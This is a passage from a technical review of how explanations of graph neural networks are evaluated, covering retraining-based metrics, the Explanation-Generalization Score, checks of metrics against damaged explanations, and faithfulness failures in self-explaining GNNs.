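| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM versions almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. Grad-CAM marks smooth regions whose outline may follow the object, so the outline could leak information about the object to the retrained model. Noise breaks up the outline and would reduce this leak, which could explain the reversed ranking. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that some of the retrained models may not have converged.

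Robust fidelity does as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so fine-tuning made a difference only on CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM. On the text datasets, plain fidelity was already nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues recommend first removing random parts of the input to see how quickly the model loses accuracy, and using F-Fidelity only if the loss is quick. All these tests compare an explainer with noisier copies of itself, which is easier than comparing two explainers that make different kinds of mistakes.

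F-Fidelity would take much less time than *GInX-Eval* on graphs. One fine-tuning of the GIN on MNISTbin took 225 seconds. To evaluate twelve explainers at ten levels with five seeds, *GInX-Eval* would need 600 such runs, or about 37 hours, while F-Fidelity would need one run per seed.

Fine-tuning a copy of the GNN on randomly cut graphs doesn't entirely solve the problem of substitute evidence. Random removal sometimes deletes m1 or m2, which can train the copy to use m3 and m4 as a backup. The copy may then keep its prediction when m1 and m2 are removed, although the original GNN would not. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the two models' predictions on the same lightly cut graphs. If the predictions often differ, the score describes the copy rather than the original GNN.

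### Masking and retraining on the same subgraphs

Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, compare a frozen model with a retrained one on the same explanations. Their graphs have several types of node, such as films, actors and directors. A meta-path is a sequence of node types that links two nodes, such as film–actor–film for two films that share an actor. Their first model, HAN, learns an attention weight for each neighbour and each meta-path. Their second, HAN-GCN, replaces the neighbour attention weights with the fixed weights of a GCN.

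One evaluation ranks the nodes around each target by gradient saliency, keeps the top ones, and measures the performance of the original model on the full graph, the original model on the kept nodes, and a new model trained on the kept nodes.

With HAN on ACM, a network of research papers, all three results stayed close even when few nodes remained. With HAN-GCN on the film dataset IMDB, the original model did clearly worse on the kept nodes, but the new model recovered most of the drop and at some sizes did better than the original on the full graph. Both models used the same kept nodes, so the original model's drop can't mean that those nodes lacked the necessary information.

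Jiang and colleagues interpret the improvement as denoising, meaning that the explanation discards neighbours that worsen the model's predictions. That is plausible, but they report no retraining on random nodes, and a smaller random neighbourhood might help too. The target node's own features may also be enough for much of the task. The random control matters because, in their tests with frozen models, random nodes often preserved the prediction too. For HAN on ACM, the prediction stayed the same 97.6% of the time with the salient nodes and 89.2% with random ones. For HAN-GCN on DBLP, a network of authors, the figure was 93.6% for both. The retraining test also keeps the explanation instead of removing it, and Hooker and colleagues found that this version hardly separates explainers.

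### Which question each procedure answers

In the example with two interchangeable pairs of edges, the original GNN uses m1 and m2 and ignores m3 and m4, although either pair would be enough.

| Procedure | Question | If the explainer marks m1 and m2 | If it marks m3 and m4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, original model | Does this model rely on these edges? | confidence falls | no change |
| Remove and retrain (ROAR, *GInX-Eval*, Reproducibility−) | Do these edges tell a model something about the label that the rest of the graph doesn't? | accuracy recovers | accuracy recovers |
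| Keep and retrain (Reproducibility+, Jiang and colleagues) | Do these edges contain enough information for some model? | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |
| F-Fidelity | Does a copy of this model that is used to missing edges rely on these? | accuracy falls, unless the copy has learned the backup | little change, unless the copy has come to rely on the backup |

The procedure in the first row assumes that the cut graph is not too different from the graphs the GNN was trained on. Only the first and last procedures can distinguish the pair that the GNN uses from the pair that it ignores. Retraining is the better choice when the user wants to learn about the phenomenon itself, for example when a chemist wants to know whether a marked group carries information about toxicity that the rest of the molecule lacks.

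## Testing whether explanations help a model on shifted data

Retraining can't reveal a shortcut that holds in both the training and the test graphs. If b1 accompanies the motif in nearly every graph of a dataset, a GNN trained on b1 alone will be accurate, and an explanation that marks only b1 will look informative. An evaluator can test whether an explanation marks the real cause of the label by measuring accuracy on data where such shortcuts no longer hold.

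### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two situations. In a removal test, the OOD input is a fragment of a graph, and the shift is an unwanted side effect of the cut. *GInX-Eval*, for example, illustrates how a GNN can represent the explanation of a toxic molecule as closer to the non-toxic molecules. In a generalisation test, the evaluator deliberately chooses whole graphs that differ from the training graphs, such as heavier molecules, to measure accuracy on them.

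Faithfulness can change on shifted data. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) kept each explanation fixed and altered the rest of the graph, either by deleting random edges or by replacing it with the corresponding part of another graph from the same data. They then scored how stable the model's output was. CIGA, a GNN designed to work across different kinds of data, scored 65 out of 100 on familiar data, the lowest of three models, and 85 on shifted data, the highest.

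### The Explanation-Generalization Score

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal use generalisation tests to compare explainers in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (February 2026). They assume that every graph consists of a causal subgraph C, which determines the label Y, and a separate spurious subgraph S, which at most correlates with Y. The environment (the conditions under which the data arose) can change S but not P(Y | C). A model that relies on C should therefore remain accurate on shifted data, while one that relies on S may not.

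Zhang and colleagues reason backwards from this. If training a GNN to focus on an explanation makes it more accurate on shifted data, the explanation probably marks C. They train an ordinary GNN, collect an explainer's output, and use it to divide the nodes into relevant and irrelevant ones. They then train a second GNN with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_v \Big(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat y_c\Big)^2$$

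The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $a_v$ is 1 for irrelevant nodes and 0 for the others, $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to node $v$'s features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore pushes the GNN towards predictions that don't change when the features of irrelevant nodes change slightly. Zhang and colleagues penalise large gradients on irrelevant nodes instead of rewarding them on relevant ones because nobody knows how large a relevant node's gradient should be.

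Such penalties were used before they were applied to graphs. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) tested them on data with a decoy rule that works in training but fails at test time. Giunchiglia, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training GNNs using Explanation Directed Message Passing*, guided GNNs more directly, by passing messages only from the nodes and edges that an explainer marked as important.

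The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain in performance on the shifted data:

$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

Performance here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. If it rises from 0.70 to 0.74, the score is 0.04/0.70, or 5.7%. The same rise from 0.90 to 0.94 gives a score of only 4.4%, although it removes 40% of the errors instead of 13%. Scores from datasets of different difficulty therefore aren't directly comparable.

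### Design and results

Zhang and colleagues used two synthetic datasets, TRIANGLE and PENTAGON, and two molecular ones, MUTAG and fluoride-carbonyl. They made the synthetic graphs with ShapeGGen, the generator from GraphXAI. A positive graph contains triangles or pentagons, and a negative graph is a positive one with an edge missing from each triangle or pentagon. From the molecular datasets, they kept only molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of the annotated groups.

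They created shifts by dividing each dataset into four bands by one property at a time, such as molecular weight or the number of motifs, then training on one band and testing on the other three. With three properties for each synthetic dataset, four for each molecular one, and five-fold cross-validation, this gave 280 training sets. On each, they trained four architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN) in ten versions: one unguided, one guided by the ground truth, and one guided by each of eight explainers. In total, they trained 11,200 models.

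With GAT, guidance by the ground truth gave a positive score in all 32 cases that the paper's main results list.

| Dataset | Property that shifts | Lowest and highest EGS over four bands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRIANGLE | number of motifs | 3.06 to 10.58 |
| TRIANGLE | nodes per motif, with attachments | 3.55 to 8.70 |
| PENTAGON | number of motifs | 1.42 to 7.76 |
| PENTAGON | nodes per motif, with attachments | 0.58 to 4.06 |
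| MUTAG | molecular weight | 2.73 to 10.35 |
| MUTAG | rotatable bonds | 0.01 to 4.62 |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | molecular weight | 0.49 to 5.04 |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | rotatable bonds | 0.33 to 2.40 |

The median is about 3.5%. Other architectures gained less, and GIN did worse with guidance than without it in two bands of the fluoride-carbonyl data.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ground truth with explainers' output on MUTAG, most explainers still produced gains, but much smaller ones. Input×Gradient lowered accuracy in two of the four bands. On TRIANGLE, many explainers produced gains of exactly zero, while saliency and PGExplainer produced non-zero gains in three bands.

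### One pattern per explainer

The zeros come from the way the evaluation turns explanations into masks. For each graph, Zhang and colleagues keep the 30% of nodes that the explainer scored highest. They look for the connected pattern that recurs most often among these explanations. The pattern must have at least three nodes for synthetic graphs and at least two for molecules. Finally, they mark every occurrence of that pattern as relevant, whether or not the explainer marked it there.

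On TRIANGLE, the most common pattern was often a path of three nodes. Every node in a connected graph of three or more nodes lies on such a path, so the mask covers the whole graph. The penalty then has no irrelevant nodes to act on, the guided GNN trains exactly like the ordinary one, and the score is zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. An explainer that marked most of each triangle plus a few stray nodes could score zero, the same as one that marked nodes at random.

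Even where the pattern is more specific, EGS doesn't evaluate the explanations a user would see. An explainer could be wrong about many individual molecules and still score well if its most common fragment is correct. The procedure also works poorly when a class has several causes, as in MUTAG, because a single pattern can't represent them all. Using each graph's own mask would avoid both problems, though the masks would be noisier.

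### Reporting the best of three

For each band, the reported EGS is the highest of the three scores that pair it with the other bands, which favours positive results. If guidance had no effect and the three scores varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest would be positive 87.5% of the time and would average about 2.5 percentage points, not far below the median gain in the table.

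Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the ground-truth results. If it were the explanation and the 32 scores were independent, all of them would be positive only about 1.4% of the time. But taking the highest of three scores makes the small gains very hard to interpret. It also affects comparisons between explainers, because an explainer with erratic results gets a higher maximum than a steady one with the same average. Reporting the mean and the worst of the three scores would fix this without extra experiments.

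### Is the gain due to the mask?

A penalty on gradients can improve generalisation even if it acts on the wrong nodes, because it limits how closely the GNN fits the training data. This is called regularisation. For two classes, the sum inside the penalty simplifies to

$$\sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat y_c = (1 - 2p)\,\nabla_v z$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first class and $z$ is its log-odds. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and $\nabla_v z$ stays the same, the squared penalty falls from 0.64 to 0.04 times the squared gradient. A GNN can therefore reduce the penalty sixteenfold just by becoming less confident, without relying any less on the irrelevant nodes. Almost any mask would encourage this.

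Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, point out the related flaw that a GNN can satisfy the penalty by shrinking the gradients of all nodes, including relevant ones. They divide the penalty on irrelevant nodes by the same sum over all nodes. Shrinking every gradient equally then doesn't change the ratio, and with two classes the factor $(1-2p)$ also cancels.

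#### The missing control

The obvious check is to guide a GNN with random masks that mark as many nodes as the explainer's masks do. Zhang and colleagues did not run this check. Their 11,200 models all belong to ten versions, none of which uses random masks. If an explainer's masks raised balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74 and random masks raised it to 0.73, the relative gains would be 5.7% and 4.3%, a difference of only 1.4 percentage points.

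*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) shows how much this control can matter. It examines two methods that train a model that answers questions about images to focus on the regions people consider relevant. The test questions had different typical answers from the training questions, so memorised answers no longer worked.

| Training | Accuracy with the first method (%) | Accuracy with the second method (%) |
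|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions that people marked | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Fixed random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |

Nearly all of the gain came from regularisation. Shrestha and colleagues got 48.9% without using any regions, by adding a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data. All these methods also lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84.0% without guidance to 73.9% when the first method used the regions that people marked. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies, because a model that had learned to use the right evidence shouldn't get much worse on familiar data.

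One EGS result looks similar. The largest gain, 10.58%, is for the TRIANGLE band with the most motifs. Under the same band label, guidance lowered GAT's balanced accuracy on familiar data from 0.69 to 0.59. The standard deviations are large (0.06 and 0.10), so this raises the possibility of regularisation but doesn't prove it.

TRIANGLE also has no planted shortcut for guidance to remove. Its positive and negative graphs differ only by the edges missing from the motifs, and the shift changes the number or size of the motifs. An ordinary GNN may fail on the shifted graphs because of their size alone. The node features also encode each node's position in the whole graph, so the features of a triangle's nodes carry information about everything around it. The penalty does not prevent the GNN from using that information.

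#### Evidence that the content of the mask matters

Regularisation sometimes explains only part of the gain. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned language models on explanations made of random words. Most kinds of random explanation gave better results than no explanation, but real explanations gave the best results. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) found that shifted or misplaced masks made guided models worse. Input×Gradient's negative scores on MUTAG also suggest that a bad mask can do harm.

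Younesian and colleagues provide a more direct test on graphs because they planted the shortcut. Their training graphs contain a purple node for one class and a cyan node for the other, while the test graphs contain neither. Guiding the models with correct masks raised test accuracy from 51–60%, depending on the architecture, to 71–74%. But the standard deviations over five seeds were 18 to 21 points, and they used no random masks either. On graphs of handwritten digits with coloured patches as shortcuts, guidance helped three of the four architectures, and none exceeded 34% accuracy.

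Better generalisation also doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the marked evidence. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) guided image classifiers with masks drawn by medical experts. Accuracy on shifted data improved, but a closer match between a classifier's saliency maps and the masks did not reliably predict better generalisation. It did on a synthetic dataset with a planted shortcut, so success on synthetic graphs may not carry over to molecules.

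*Where Not to Learn* (2026) adds another useful control for image classifiers, in which the same masks are used only to alter the training images, with no penalty on the explanation. On graphs, this control would help separate the value of the mask from the effect of the penalty.

### Why a faithful explanation can score badly

Suppose the GNN in the 20-edge example uses b1 as a shortcut, so a faithful explainer marks b1. Guided training then makes a new GNN rely more on b1 and less on the motif, but b1 no longer accompanies the motif in the shifted data. Balanced accuracy might fall from 0.70 to 0.55, giving an EGS of −21%. An unfaithful explainer that marked the motif, perhaps because it tends to mark densely connected regions, could raise balanced accuracy to 0.74, giving an EGS of 5.7%.

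EGS correctly gives the motif a higher score if the goal is to identify what causes the label, but a user who wants to know what the GNN relies on needs the explanation that marks b1. A low EGS can result from an inaccurate explanation of a good model or an accurate explanation of a bad one.

Guided training can still test faithfulness if the second model learns to imitate the original model instead of predicting the true labels. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained "student" models to imitate a text classifier in this way. The students received explanations during training but not at test time, and an explanation scored well if it helped them predict the classifier's outputs on new texts. Under this test, marking b1 should help, because a student that relies on b1 will reproduce the original GNN's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

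Pruthi and colleagues also tested random explanations. In one comparison with 4,000 film reviews, student models matched the classifier 71.1% of the time without explanations, 75.8% with random ones and 78.1% with explanations based on the classifier's attention weights. The gain from random explanations was not statistically significant, but it was about two-thirds of the gain from attention-based ones.

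## Checking the metric before trusting its verdict

The tests described so far often disagree, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which score is wrong. An evaluator can test a metric on explanations whose correct ranking is already known, by taking a good explanation, damaging copies of it by known amounts, and checking whether the metric ranks the original first.

### Damaged copies

Three kinds of damage are useful. A noisy copy adds random numbers to the edge scores. A permuted copy shuffles the scores among the edges, keeping the same values but assigning them to the wrong edges. An inverted copy reverses the ranking, so the edges that the explainer scored lowest come first. The results below are for the 20-edge example, with four edges marked each time and the same invented confidences as before.

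| Copy | Marked edges | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | m1, m2, m3, b1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Noisy | m1, m2, b1, b2 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Permuted (average) | any four | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Inverted | four background edges | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Both scores get the order right. A single shuffle would be a weaker test, because about one shuffle in 75 puts at least three motif edges back on top. All copies also need to be the same size, because an inverted mask that keeps most of the graph can look sufficient, as the Inverse control in *GInX-Eval* did.

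We know how an explanation should rank against its shuffled and inverted versions only if the original is good. Shuffling an explanation that was no better than chance doesn't make it worse, and inverting a very bad one improves it.

### Six metrics on tabular data

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) ran this kind of test on six metrics. They used 13 tables of ordinary data, on subjects such as wine quality and concrete strength, and no graphs. They trained four types of model on each table and explained them with four methods, including SHAP and LIME. They expressed each explanation as one curve per feature, showing how the feature's value affects the prediction.

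They then made four damaged copies of the original, which they call a degradation ladder. In three, they added noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own. In the fourth, they shuffled each curve's values, so an effect that belonged to old houses, for example, might now belong to new ones. The table shows how often, in percent, each metric ranked the original above the damaged copy. Guessing would give 50%.

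| Metric | Mean (%) | Permuted (%) | Noise 0.5 (%) | Noise 1 (%) | Noise 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's metric | 96.7 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| Infidelity | 73.8 | 34.7 | 75.7 | 88.7 | 96.2 |
| Sparseness | 34.6 | 29.1 | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| Complexity | 32.4 | 28.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 33.8 |

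Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features with their average values and checks whether the output changes in line with the sum of their attributions. Selbæk and Hammer's metric adds up the curves to make a predictor and measures how well this predictor reproduces the model's output on unseen data. The difference between the two metrics is not statistically significant, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim theirs is better.

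Sparseness and complexity did worse than guessing on every copy. Both measure how concentrated the attributions are on a few features, and noise tends to inflate some features' attributions relative to others. Benchmarks often report the two alongside faithfulness metrics, although neither was designed to measure faithfulness.

Infidelity measures the error in using attributions to predict how the output changes when the input changes slightly. It handled noise well but usually gave the permuted copy the better score. Selbæk and Hammer argue that this happens because shuffling leaves the size of the attributions unchanged and infidelity mostly responds to size. The noise results fit this explanation, since noise at strength 2 multiplies a curve's variance by about five. But a metric that responded only to size should score about 50% on the permuted copy, so something else must explain why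 infidelity scored only 35%.

Max-sensitivity probably did well for the wrong reason. It measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and noise and shuffling both turn smooth curves into jagged ones. If the evaluator flipped the sign of every curve, the explanation would be exactly wrong but just as smooth, so it would get the same max-sensitivity score as the original. An inverted copy would have revealed this problem, but the ladder doesn't include one.

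Selbæk and Hammer's metric has no direct equivalent for edge masks, because a column means the same thing in every row of a table, whereas the edges of different graphs don't correspond to each other. The success rates therefore don't carry over to graphs, but the procedure and the warning about concentration do. The concentration problem is worse on graphs, because shuffling scores among edges leaves any measure of their concentration unchanged.

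### When two sound metrics disagree

Two metrics can both pass these tests and still rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features whose score is 20 when all four are present. The last two columns correspond to Fid− and Fid+.

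| Marked features | Score with only these | Score without these | Fall when keeping only these (lower is better) | Fall when removing these (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Features 2 and 3 are the best explanation by sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 are the best by necessity. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so attributions with exactly those values have an infidelity of zero. These attributions rank features 1 and 2 highest, although that pair comes last by both sufficiency and necessity. The three criteria disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

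Inverted copies wouldn't reveal this disagreement. The inverse of "3 and 4" is "1 and 2", and the inverse of "2 and 3" is "1 and 4". Each inverse is worse than its original on both criteria. When an explanation covers exactly half of the input, sufficiency and necessity must agree on whether it beats its inverse, because both compare the same two scores.

One such case is enough to establish rank non-equivalence, so the result does not show how common these cases are. Selbæk and Hammer give some indication of their frequency for tabular data. When they ranked the four explanation methods for one model at a time, the average rank correlation between their metric and faithfulness correlation was only 0.45, although both metrics had done very well on the ladder.

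Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement won't settle such disagreements. Marking a set of features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and each criterion tests one of these meanings. The evaluator therefore has to choose a criterion based on what the explanation is for.

Their main example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. The notice would give someone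 whose credit use was misreported no reason to check it.

### The same problem in GNN metrics

Azzolin and colleagues analysed this problem for graphs in their 2025 paper on faithfulness. They call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. A strictly faithful explanation is both. Nobody can try every change, so each metric tries a selection. The degree of sufficiency of an explanation $R$ is

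$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)\big]$$

where $p_R$ is a distribution over altered graphs that still contain $R$, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. Necessity has the same form, but the alterations are to $R$ and the rest of the graph stays fixed. Most of the metrics in the literature are special cases. Fid−, robust Fid− and GraphXAI's unfaithfulness, for example, differ only in their choice of $p_R$ and $d$.

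For some GNNs and graphs, changing only the distribution of altered graphs can provably move the score across the entire range of $d$. A reader therefore can't interpret a metric's value without knowing which alterations it used. A bank, for example, could exploit this by choosing favourable settings and not disclosing them.

Their experimental evidence is weaker than the proof. They compared three models on Motif2, a synthetic dataset. When the alterations included swapping in the rest of another graph, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When the alterations only deleted a fixed number of edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. The standard deviations were 1 to 3 points, so the change in ranking could be due to chance.

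#### Metrics that ignore useless edges

Azzolin and colleagues also found that common necessity metrics don't penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a one-layer GNN classifies the node at the end of a long chain. Only the edge to its direct neighbour can affect the prediction. An explanation with just that edge and one with the whole chain get the same Fid+, because deleting either disconnects the node from its neighbour. Robust Fid+ has the same flaw, because its chance of deleting the important edge doesn't depend on how many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

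Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. Useless edges then take up some of the deletions and lower the score, as with the cap in F-Fidelity.

The number of deletions shouldn't depend on the size of the explanation, because that would bring the flaw back. It shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them useful, and the evaluator randomly deletes one explanation edge for every ten edges in the graph. In a 10-edge graph, the useful edge is deleted half the time, but in a 20-edge graph it is always deleted. Azzolin and colleagues recommend basing the number on the average graph size in the dataset.

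One test compared the top 30% of edges with the top 90% in GSAT's explanations for Motif2. Robust Fid+ rose slightly for the larger explanations, from 18 to 21, while the score with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34. Fixing the number of deletions still doesn't penalise explanations that leave something out, so the evaluator also needs a sufficiency score.

### What strict faithfulness costs

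For many ordinary GNNs, an explanation with a perfect faithfulness score would be useless. Azzolin and colleagues consider injective GNNs, which give different representations to different neighbourhoods. A GNN needs this property to distinguish as many graphs as message passing allows, but it also makes the output change at least slightly with any change in the receptive field. A strictly sufficient explanation must therefore include the entire receptive field in node classification and the entire graph in graph classification, whatever the GNN has learned.

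This result depends on counting every change in output, however small. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who tolerates small changes can still find short and informative explanations. The result is a reason not to treat a perfect score as the goal, and it fits the earlier finding that marking all 20 edges gave the best characterization score.

#### Leaks in self-explaining models

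Self-explaining GNNs should avoid the problem. One module, the detector, selects a subgraph, and a second module, the classifier, makes the prediction from it. In principle, a small explanation can then be strictly faithful. In practice, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* already reported in 2023 that popular models had poor faithfulness, and Azzolin and colleagues identify four ways in which information from the rest of the graph reaches the classifier:

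- The classifier receives the detector's internal representations, which already mix in information from neighbouring nodes, instead of the original features.
- The detector gives unselected edges a low weight instead of zero, so their messages still get through.
- The final readout combines all nodes, including unselected ones.
- Some layers link distant nodes directly, for instance through a virtual node connected to every other node.

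Closing these leaks in existing models had mixed effects on accuracy. Restricting the readout to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. Setting the weights of unselected edges to zero improved both faithfulness and accuracy for a model called RAGE on all four datasets. But the same change lowered GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24, probably because exact zeros make gradient-based training difficult.

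On two popular datasets, the fixes mostly didn't help. An ordinary GIN did about as well as the specialised models, whose explanations tended to score all parts of the graph nearly equally. Those tasks may have no small subgraph to find.

Even a model without leaks can be unfaithful, because a change to an irrelevant part of the graph can make the detector select a different subgraph, which can change the prediction. Faithfulness also matters for models meant to work on shifted data. Azzolin and colleagues prove that selecting exactly the right subgraph doesn't protect a model from the shift unless the subgraph is also strictly sufficient.

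### Explanations that carry only a code

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, describe a worse failure. Their example is a set of graphs with red and blue nodes, where the task is to say which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which reveal nothing about the answer. A self-explaining GNN can solve the task as follows:

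1. The detector counts the red and blue nodes.
2. It selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise.
3. The classifier predicts "red" when it receives green and "blue" when it receives violet.

The model always predicts correctly, but its explanations never contain a red or blue node. The detector makes the decision and encodes it in the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a solution of this kind can achieve the best possible loss for five published self-explaining designs. The training objective then doesn't favour an explanation that shows the basis for the decision over one that only encodes the result.

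#### Metrics that miss the code

To test faithfulness metrics, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give explanations unrelated to their predictions and measured how many of these explanations each metric rejected. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if at least one of 50 altered graphs changes the predicted class.

Several metrics failed on at least one dataset. Robust Fid− rejected almost none of the green and violet explanations, because it deletes only edges and the model counts nodes. It had ranked damaged copies of correct explanations almost perfectly in its own paper's tests, but those tests used motifs made of edges, so they couldn't reveal this weakness. Ordinary Fid− fails on the green node for another reason. When only that node is left, the red and blue counts tie at zero, and the rule for ties gives the same answer as before.

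Their alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), covers every kind of deletion:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

EST measures the largest change in the model's output across all graphs that contain the explanation and lie within the full graph, though in practice it tries only a sample of them. Removing enough red nodes from a mostly red graph changes the prediction, so EST can detect that the green node is a bad explanation. In every case where another metric rejected almost none of the bad explanations, EST rejected at least about half.

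Because EST takes the maximum, one unfamiliar graph that confuses the model is enough to reject a faithful explanation, and trying more graphs can only increase the number of rejections. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to trust a bad explanation than to doubt a good one. That is reasonable for an audit, but such a strict test is a poor choice for ranking explainers on a GNN that is sensitive to small cuts. EST also can't detect when an explanation is padded with irrelevant parts of the graph. On a dataset of film reviews, GSAT marked the entire graph every time and had a rejection rate of zero.

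#### Without deliberate training

The same failure can occur in ordinary training. Azzolin and colleagues trained the models with their usual objectives, but chose settings that favoured small explanations.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by Fid− (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 |
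| MNIST superpixels | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| MNIST superpixels | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

On the digits, SMGNN highlighted background pixels, while GSAT correctly marked the digit. On the film reviews, however, SMGNN picked out emotional words. We therefore cannot predict from the model or its accuracy whether its explanations will be meaningful. Pushing the models towards small explanations probably contributed to the failures, since no small subgraph can show which of two colours is more common.

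*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* offers a way around this for some tasks. Its dual-channel models pair a self-explaining GNN with a simple linear classifier, so the classifier can handle a counting rule and the GNN a motif. This made explanations considerably more faithful on a dataset that needed both, but brought no clear gain on one where the linear classifier had nothing to contribute.

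### Checks before comparing explainers

An evaluator can run most of these checks on a few hundred graphs before starting the actual comparison:

1. **Fix the question.** Decide whether users need to know what the prediction depends on or what is enough to produce it, and choose the metric accordingly. Report exactly how the metric alters the graphs.
2. **Rank damaged copies.** Use cases where the right explanation is known, such as the GNNs whose weights Matuszek and colleagues set by hand. The original should beat noisy, permuted and inverted copies of the same size. Count each dataset once, as Selbæk and Hammer do, because results from the same data aren't independent. A metric that guessed would get at least 10 of 13 datasets right about 5% of the time.
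3. **Add useless edges.** In node classification, edges well outside the receptive field can't affect the prediction. If adding them to an explanation doesn't worsen its necessity score, the metric can't penalise padding, and explanations need to be the same size.
4. **Score the whole graph and an empty explanation.** If either gets the best score, the metric rewards size.
5. **Try an explanation that is wrong in a systematic way.** The green and violet nodes are one example. If the metric accepts them, it may be altering only edges when the model relies on nodes or features.
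6. **Change the alteration.** Repeat a small part of the comparison with a different kind of removal and several training seeds. If the order of the explainers changes by more than it does between seeds, the result belongs to the metric as much as to the explainers.

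## Reading benchmarks that rank explainers differently

Benchmarks recommend different explainers. GraphXAI favoured SubgraphX on its generated data, while a benchmark from July 2026 recommends Input×Gradient for most tasks. In the first version of *GInX-Eval*, removing the edges that Integrated Gradients ranked highest harmed performance less after fine-tuning than removing random edges. After looking at several such comparisons, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that the state of the art remains unclear. The rankings could all be correct, since each applies to particular models, tasks and scores.

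### A benchmark that favours Input×Gradient

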